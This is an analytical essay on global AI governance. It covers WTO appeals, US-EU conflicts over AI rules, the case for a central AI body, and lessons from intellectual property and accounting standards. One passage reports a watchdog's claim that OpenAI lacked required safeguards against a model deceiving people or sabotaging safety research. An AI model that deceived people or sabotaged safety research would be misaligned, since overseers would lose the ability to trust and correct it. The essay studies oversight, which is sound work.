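Stewart (2020) pointed out in *WTO Appellate Body Issues Reports on Australia’s Plain Packaging Requirements* that the plain packaging reports were the last the Appellate Body could issue until governments reformed it. The Appellate Body still has no judges, so a losing government can appeal a panel's ruling to stop it from becoming final.

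If Honduras lost the same case today, it could appeal and prevent a final ruling in Australia's favour. Australia would keep its law, but other governments would be less sure that they could copy it. If the United States won another case like the one on modified crops, the EU could appeal and the WTO would not authorise retaliation. The United States could still impose tariffs on its own authority, which a small country would find much harder.

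More than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Australia, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined. Regional agreements have their own panels, so the WTO's lack of a working appeals body wouldn't stop Canada and the United States from getting a ruling on the source-code clause in their trade agreement.

### Scoring the AI conflicts

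None of the AI conflicts so far has reached a trade panel, so they must be judged by their results. The table applies three tests: which side's wording governments adopted or kept, who visibly behaved differently afterwards, and which side could have punished the other or the developers concerned.

| Conflict | Whose text won? | Whose conduct changed? | Who could enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company coverage in the Council of Europe convention: United States against European Commission | Split: parties must address risks from companies but can choose how | Nobody's, so far | Neither, through the convention |
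| American pressure on the AI Act: United States against EU | EU: the duties for general-purpose models survived | Developers', partly: most leading Western ones signed the EU's code | Both: EU fines, American tariffs |
| UN scientific panel: United States against most of the General Assembly | The majority | Nobody's, so far | Neither |
| Source-code clause at the WTO: supporters against opponents, whom the United States in effect joined in 2023 | Opponents: the clause disappeared | Nobody's | Neither at the WTO; older regional clauses still apply |

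If a win on text counts as one point and a split as half, the United States scores 1.5 out of 4, which is poor for a country with so much of the world's frontier AI development. Its only full point is for the source-code clause, where it won by abandoning a position it had held for years.

The score depends on judgement. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk systems, and someone who thought American threats had caused the delay would call the second conflict a split, giving the United States 2 points. It would have more if the first test measured what a text requires, since American negotiators had good reason to be content with a convention and a UN panel that do not constrain American developers.

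### Four explanations

The idea that the larger market usually prevails does not fit these cases well. The United States overwhelmingly lost the vote on the UN panel despite its large market, and the other three conflicts had large markets on both sides. A narrower explanation fits better: a large market can influence how companies behave when they sell there.

Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies can escape rules that depend on where they do their work. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and so arguably avoided liability in the EU, even though Europeans could use the finished service. This approach doesn't work as well against the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they train their models. A developer can avoid those duties by leaving the EU market, but it would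 lose its European customers.

*Enforcement.* The only row with a visible change in developers' conduct is also the only one in which a regulator could fine them. That supports the idea that enforceable rules prevail, though it is only one case and many of those developers already had safety policies. Enforcement is much worse at explaining which texts governments adopt, because governments are more careful about promises they can be held to. They created a UN panel with no power to give orders, but dropped the source-code clause from a WTO text that could have bound them.

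A table of open conflicts also omits some effects of enforcement, because officials may drop a proposal before anyone objects. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite research showing that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The European trade officials who asked for changes to the draft AI Act in 2021 feared a similar clash.

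A government that can walk away from an agreement should get more of what it wants in it. This fits the Council of Europe's convention, where European officials made concessions to keep the United States in the talks. The United States didn't get everything it wanted, partly because the EU already had its own law coming and could also manage without a strong treaty. The WTO talks fit too, since the source-code clause did not last long after it lost American support. The UN panel doesn't fit, because the General Assembly could create it by majority vote and so didn't need any particular country's consent.

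Existing rules should tend to survive, because changing a rule usually takes more agreement than keeping it. This explains the most outcomes. The AI Act's duties for frontier models survived American pressure, the Council of Europe's convention let each side keep its own approach to companies, and the WTO still has no source-code clause while regional agreements still have theirs. The exception is the UN panel, which was new, although it left every existing rule in place. But a prediction that little will change is easy to get right over a few years, and this explanation doesn't account for how the AI Act came to exist.

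Four cases are too few to settle which explanation is best. If the four explanations were no more accurate than a coin toss, each would still have a 31% chance of being right in at least three cases. The chance that at least one of them would reach that score is about 78%, assuming their predictions were independent. A record of three out of four is therefore weak support for the advantage of existing rules.

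The four cases also aren't a fair sample. All of them involve the United States, and three are mainly disputes between it and its allies or the UN. None is a direct clash between two binding rules on frontier safety, because hardly any such rules exist yet. A trade ruling against an actual model inspection would be better evidence than all four combined.

### One central body or many forums?

The conflicts above happen partly because no single body is in charge, so a natural response is to create one organisation for AI. Cihon and colleagues compared the record of centralised systems, such as the WTO for trade, with that of fragmented ones, such as environmental treaties, and found good arguments for both.

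One central body can stop forums from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators were trying to reduce those gases, but the Protocol's members took decades to agree to phase them down. A central body also saves money. Small countries and campaign groups can't afford to send experts to every meeting, while large companies and governments can, so having many forums tends to favour the already powerful.

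The main arguments against a central body are that it would be slow and rigid. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate tariff cuts, while the trade round that produced the WTO had 125 participants and took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, and that companies would have only one organisation to lobby. They worry most that a weak body would survive and hinder better ones.

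Forum shopping may not always be harmful. Campaigners frustrated with slow UN talks on landmines helped move the issue to a separate process, which produced a ban in 1997. A similar move on AI was less successful. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. The move kept the proposal alive in a weaker form, the Global Partnership on AI, created in 2020. The United States joined, but the partnership mostly ran research projects.

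Klein and Patrick answer the case for one organisation by arguing that it won't happen, because AI raises too many different problems and involves too many rivals for any single body. They want governments to agree on shared principles early so that the various forums fit together better. They point to cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its rules extremely fragmented.

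In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) thinks both sides of the debate wrongly treat AI as one subject. He accepts that it is reasonably accurate to say overlapping forums govern commercial AI. But he argues that military and intelligence AI belongs to opposed security blocs, which have no shared institutions to centralise or coordinate. He expects technical cooperation on commercial systems to continue alongside an arms race.

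The first half of this is persuasive, since nearly all the forums that discuss frontier models exclude military uses or say little about them. The prediction is less convincing. Max relies heavily on an account of EU-Russia relations in which energy trade continued through years of political crisis, but the EU sharply cut its purchases of Russian gas after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Commercial and strategic AI are also hard to separate when governments buy models from the same companies that sell them to the public.

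In 2020 Cihon and colleagues suggested watching three things before deciding whether to centralise: whether the forums contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, the forums seem to have done best at coordinating. Legislators copied the OECD's definition of AI, the OECD collects reports on the G7's code, and AI safety institutes have compared their tests. Direct contradictions are still rare, mostly because few rules are binding. The forums have done worst at filling gaps. Ministers at Seoul promised shared thresholds for severe risks, but the next host changed the agenda and no other forum took over the work.

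A permanent organisation with a mandate to work on thresholds might have continued that work. This is the strongest evidence from AI for centralising something. It is weaker evidence for a single organisation with authority over all frontier AI, because the governments that lost interest in thresholds could also have cut that organisation's budget or told it to study something else. The United States, which objects even to a UN panel that can't recommend policy, would probably not give a stronger body much power.

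Cihon and colleagues allow for a smaller version, in which a central body covers a few closely related issues and governments renegotiate its rules at intervals. Incident reporting looks like a good candidate. After a serious accident, a developer might have to report to California and the EU on different deadlines, and the US government might have to warn China's, but no institution would receive all the reports. A single register could show that models from three companies had failed in the same way, and governments wouldn't have to agree on thresholds first. It would need strict security, because the reports could also help attackers.

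## Do the lessons of intellectual property hold when developers write the rules?

Intellectual property is a good guide to how developers defend their secrets, but a poor one to how AI safety rules spread or who enforces them. Of the six lessons compared below, one holds, two hold in part and three fail. International accounting standards, which a private body writes and governments adopt, are a better guide to who will write the detailed rules for AI.

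| Question | Intellectual property | Frontier AI safety | Does the lesson hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies need governments? | Yes, to create exclusive rights | Not to limit themselves, but yes to limit rivals | Holds in part |
| Whom do the rules bind? | Mainly copiers and other governments | Mainly the companies that negotiate them | Fails |
| Do strict rules spread automatically? | Within each country, to owners from all WTO members | No | Fails |
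| Who notices a breach? | The owner, who loses sales | Often nobody outside the company | Fails |
| Can opponents use other forums? | Yes, and they did | Yes, but attempts have been partial | Holds in part |
| Do companies invoke property rights against regulators? | Yes | Yes, through trade secrecy | Holds |

### What companies can do without governments

A patent is valuable because it binds people who never agreed to it. A drug company can forbid its distributor by contract to copy a pill, but the contract can't stop a factory in another country from copying it. Dreyfuss (2017), in *Harmonization*, points out that firms cannot create exclusive rights by private agreement. She argues that the stricter clauses in the Trans-Pacific Partnership would have given the creative industries a benefit they could never get by themselves, by shrinking the public domain in every member country at consumers'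 expense.

A developer can limit its own conduct without anyone's permission. Anthropic published its first safety framework before any law required one, whereas the companies behind TRIPS had to start by lobbying Congress and trade officials.

But a company that limits itself bears the whole burden, while others get most of the benefit, so one would expect companies to do too little. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested this on 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

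These scores partly measure openness. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. Some of the 16 companies also mostly don't develop models. The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have done the same work anyway. Still, nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so the public had little other evidence of whether companies kept them.

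Companies need governments when a rule works only if rivals follow it too. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only in limited circumstances, partly because it can't make its competitors stop. A joint pause might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

### When a leading developer wants strict rules

The companies behind TRIPS wanted to impose duties on others, so they had little reason to worry that those duties would be too strict. AI developers mostly negotiate over duties they will have to follow themselves, which gives them a reason to keep the duties light.

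A leading developer may still want strict rules for its rivals. It should support a rule if:

sales gained from rivals + benefit of fewer accidents at rivals > its own extra cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader already spends $300 million a year on testing. A new law requires everyone to do the same tests and costs the leader another $20 million in paperwork. Rivals that had skipped the tests must now raise prices or release models later, which brings the leader $50 million in sales. The leader gains $30 million, not counting the benefit of avoiding accidents that might have led to harsher laws for the whole industry. If the law required twice as much testing, the leader's extra cost would rise to $320 million and it would probably oppose the law.

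This predicts that leading developers will support rules up to roughly the level of their own practice. Anthropic's support for California's law fits that prediction, since the company said the law formalised what it already did. Its later request that governments be able to block dangerous models, including its own, is harder to explain this way. Anthropic may expect governments to block its rivals more often, or it may be worried about the danger these models pose.

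A company's business model matters as well as its market position. Sell describes a similar split among computer companies over software copyright. IBM and Microsoft sold standardised software and wanted the law to forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). Sun Microsystems built customised systems and wanted to allow it, so that different companies' products could work together.

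A rule that required developers to keep the weights of powerful models secret, even after release, would divide AI companies in much the same way. It would change little for a company that sells access through an API, which already keeps its weights secret, but a company that publishes its weights would have to stop doing so for its best models. An API company that supported the rule would be much like a patent owner, because the burden would fall mainly on others. The rule might still be good for safety, so its commercial appeal isn't enough reason to reject it.

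### Why safety rules have no ratchet

The most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS spreads stricter protection because such protection is a benefit that rights holders from other countries want. A safety duty, by contrast, is mostly a burden on the company that must carry it out. If Japan promised Britain that it would test British models more thoroughly, French developers would have little reason to demand the same treatment. The main AI safety texts have no most-favoured-nation clause, and it isn't obvious what benefit one would extend.

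Commercial convenience is the nearest substitute. Dreyfuss expects companies that must follow strict trademark rules in one region to follow them everywhere, because they want a single global brand. They may then lobby for the same rules at home. Something similar could happen with safety tests. A developer that tests a model for the EU doesn't need to repeat those tests for Brazil, and Brazilian users benefit when it fixes a fault. But the developer can choose to send its safety report only to the EU. It can also keep a model out of the EU and sell it elsewhere with fewer checks.

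Officials can spread standards too. Dreyfuss describes how patent offices in rich countries train examiners from poorer ones and share their reports on whether an invention deserves a patent. Offices with few staff often rely on those reports, even when their own law is different. AI safety institutes could spread testing methods in the same way, which would help countries that can't afford their own experts. But those countries could also end up adopting another government's idea of which dangers matter.

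Unlike a TRIPS-plus agreement, neither process makes a standard hard to lower. Anthropic, for example, dropped its general promise to pause without needing anyone else's consent.

### Who notices a broken promise?

When someone copies a medicine, the patent owner can usually find the copy on sale and has a reason to complain because it is losing money. Sell notes that American owners used to report suspected infringement to the US embassy in the country concerned, which handled each case separately. After Congress tied intellectual property to trade law, the US Trade Representative's office began to monitor other countries routinely.

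A developer can break a safety promise without anyone outside noticing. If it skips a test for biological weapons risks, the model may still work perfectly, and no customer loses anything right away. A rival might lose sales to the developer but can't see that it skipped the test. The rival may also hesitate to complain if its own record isn't perfect.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group based its claim on documents that OpenAI had published. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". According to the Midas Project, the company's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI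 hadn't put them in place.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no sign that this model could. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

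The group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the risk rating. Unlike a patent owner, the group couldn't sue, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Ordinary consumer harm can prompt a more powerful complainant, such as a state government, to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, claiming that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and put children at risk. Florida's attorney general could point to millions of people in his state who had used ChatGPT. He could not do the same if a developer skipped a test on an unreleased model, because the public would not have used it.

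Employees are the most likely to notice that kind of breach. California's law protects some of them if they report a catastrophic danger. But employees who report still take a personal risk, while a patent owner that complains may win damages.

### Could critics move AI safety to another forum?

Developing countries moved drug patents to other forums to loosen TRIPS. Frontier AI has hardly any binding international rules to loosen, so those who think the present rules are too weak have the most reason to switch forums. They have at least four to try.

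In January 2024 the World Health Organization issued guidance on large AI models in health care. It recommended that governments require independent audits of these models after developers release them on a large scale. Health ministries could build on this by asking the organisation to consider models that help people make dangerous pathogens. The guidance is mainly about patients and medical services, so this would be a new subject for it.

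Unions and employers vote alongside governments at the International Labour Organization, so unions have more formal power there than at an AI summit. They could ask for an international standard to protect laboratory employees who report safety problems, which would make breaches easier to notice. The organisation's best-known recent work on AI covers software that manages workers, such as delivery drivers, but not dangerous models.

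The Council of Europe's treaty shows that a human rights body can negotiate rules on AI, but its negotiators were not trying to escape an unfavourable rule made elsewhere. Calls at the UN dialogue in Geneva for AI rules based on human rights law did not lead to any duty to test models.

France came closest to a serious attempt to move frontier AI rules into a security forum when it argued that the Security Council should take up the issue. But the United States and China can veto the Council's resolutions, so a campaign there would still need the support of the two governments it most wanted to influence.

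Military AI offers a clearer example of forum shifting. Austria and other governments were frustrated with slow talks on autonomous weapons under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so in 2023 they took the subject to the UN General Assembly. They couldn't bind the states that objected, but those states could no longer keep the subject off the agenda. The same method could work for frontier developers, though it would probably begin with another non-binding resolution.

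Campaigners would also need allies with money. Dreyfuss finds that the public's side in intellectual property talks is usually less organised and less well funded than the owners' side. The public's side seems to have done better on internet copyright in the Pacific agreement, where Google and similar companies also wanted looser rules. Banks and hospitals that fear AI-driven cyber attacks might be such allies in a campaign for stricter safety rules. The campaign for cheaper HIV drugs also had patients whose need was easy to understand, while no one yet knows who might be harmed by a future AI accident.

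### Developers as rights holders

The lessons of intellectual property apply best when a developer refuses to disclose something because it is a trade secret, since the developer is then an ordinary rights holder. TRIPS was the first international agreement to explicitly require governments to protect valuable business secrets. Trade secrets don't have to be registered, so a company can claim this protection for its weights, training methods and unpublished tests all at once.

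Dreyfuss warns that protecting trade secrets too zealously can interfere with government regulation and make it harder for employees to change jobs. She was particularly surprised that the Trans-Pacific Partnership required its members to make some misuse of secrets a crime, because it didn't require the same for patents. She thinks the drafters mainly wanted to condemn computer hacking, with China in mind. The other eleven countries kept the criminal requirement after the United States left.

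Safety law already allows such claims. Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. That is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders can't check whether the removed text contained a valuable method or an embarrassing result.

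Keeping some things secret, such as how a company guards its weights, makes models safer. Wang and colleagues accept this but think companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. Developers and safety campaigners both want governments to prevent the theft of weights. On this issue, developers do want duties placed on other people, as drug companies did.

The rules on drug test data are a warning about what developers might ask for next. TRIPS requires governments to protect certain test data that companies submit to get a medicine approved. Later agreements went further. Under the original Pacific text, a regulator would have had to wait at least five years before using the first company's data to approve a copy. The wait would have applied even if the regulator relied on another country's approval and its officials had never seen the data.

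TRIPS applies this rule only to medicines and farm chemicals, so governments don't have to extend it to AI developers. A developer could ask for it in a future trade agreement. It could reasonably argue that its safety tests are expensive and that rivals shouldn't benefit from them for free. But if an AI regulator learned from one company's tests that a common safeguard was easy to defeat, a badly drafted rule might stop it from using that knowledge when judging another company's model.

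Even the ratchet created by the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS might work in favour of secrecy. If a country promises American companies that it won't demand their source code, Chinese companies could argue that the promise protects a form of intellectual property, so the rule extends it to them. The government could answer that a source-code clause is about access to its market and creates no property right. The companies' argument is untested, but if it succeeded, limits on inspection would spread more easily than duties to allow inspection.

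### What accounting standards predict

Companies lobbied governments over TRIPS, but governments wrote the law. In accounting, a private organisation, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), decides how companies should report things like profits, pensions and debts. Büthe and Mattli report in *The New Global Rulers* that companies in more than a hundred countries use its rules. In 2002 the EU required companies listed on its stock exchanges to use them from 2005.

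Governments hand over this work mainly because companies and accountants know more about the subject. It also lets politicians avoid blame for unpopular rules. In an earlier article, Mattli and Büthe (2005), in *Global Private Governance*, explain why the results tend to favour business. A government wants to balance companies, which have to prepare accounts, against investors, who have to rely on them. The private body also depends on the companies for money and expertise, so its rules end up somewhere between what the government wants and what the companies want. A simplified version is:

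strictness of the rule = (w × what companies want) + ((1 − w) × what the government wants)

Here w is the companies' influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose that on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, companies want 2, investors want 8 and the government wants 5. If the body depends heavily on companies, so that w is 0.8, the rule's strictness is 2.6. If compulsory funding and independent experts reduced w to 0.3, it would be 4.1.

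The IASB's first budget shows how strong that dependence can be. In 2001 the board received about $11 million from 125 companies, $5 million from the five largest accounting firms, and only $1 million to $2 million from central banks and similar public bodies. A year later its chairman, David Tweedie, complained that powerful donors were threatening to withdraw their money if the board didn't pay more attention to their views.

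This analogy makes at least four predictions about AI that intellectual property doesn't.

1. **Developers may write the detailed rules before governments do.** The minimum standards for internal controls planned under the White House accord could be an early example. A government could later make those standards compulsory, as the EU did with accounting. Someone who expected a repeat of TRIPS would be watching the trade talks and might miss this.

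2. **The source of money will affect how strict the rules are.** After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress replaced the American accounting board's voluntary donations with compulsory payments from listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI, in which private bodies would set standards under public oversight. A separate institution would inspect the auditors and could fine them or take away their credentials. Its main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise auditors.

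3. **Influence will depend partly on where the standards are written.** Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms and found that a country's economic power didn't explain who won. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they say that companies did best when their national organisations told them about proposals early and helped them agree on one position. American interests tended to prevail in finance and European ones in product standards. If the main AI tests come from the international bodies that write product standards, Europe could have more influence than its few frontier developers would suggest.

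4. **Governments will intervene after a scandal.** Congress passed its new accounting law about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had produced only a voluntary American accord by early December, less than five months later. That could mean the analogy is wrong, or that an attack on one technology company didn't alarm voters as much as the loss of jobs and savings at Enron.

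The accounting case also suggests that a private rule-maker with many public supervisors will escape close control. Each government can leave the work to the others, and no single government can easily replace the private body. The EU reserved the right to reject international accounting rules, but Mattli and Büthe doubted it could use that right often, because large European companies wanted the same rules everywhere.

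A very large market has more power over a private standards body. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that his agency might reconsider its acceptance of the IASB's accounting rules if the board didn't get full and stable funding, Thomson Reuters reported. Since 2007 the agency has let foreign companies use those rules without showing how their results would look under American ones. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* quotes Atkins saying he voted for that change. American regulators could put similar pressure on a private AI standards body if the body's members needed access to the American market.

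The analogy is weakest in explaining why companies would accept the rules. In 1993 Daimler-Benz adopted American accounting rules because it wanted to sell shares in New York, and other large European companies soon did the same. Investors wanted reliable accounts because their money was at risk. A company that buys access to an AI model may care whether the model works, but it has much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from a biological attack. Governments could give developers a reason to accept the rules by buying models only from those that pass an independent audit.
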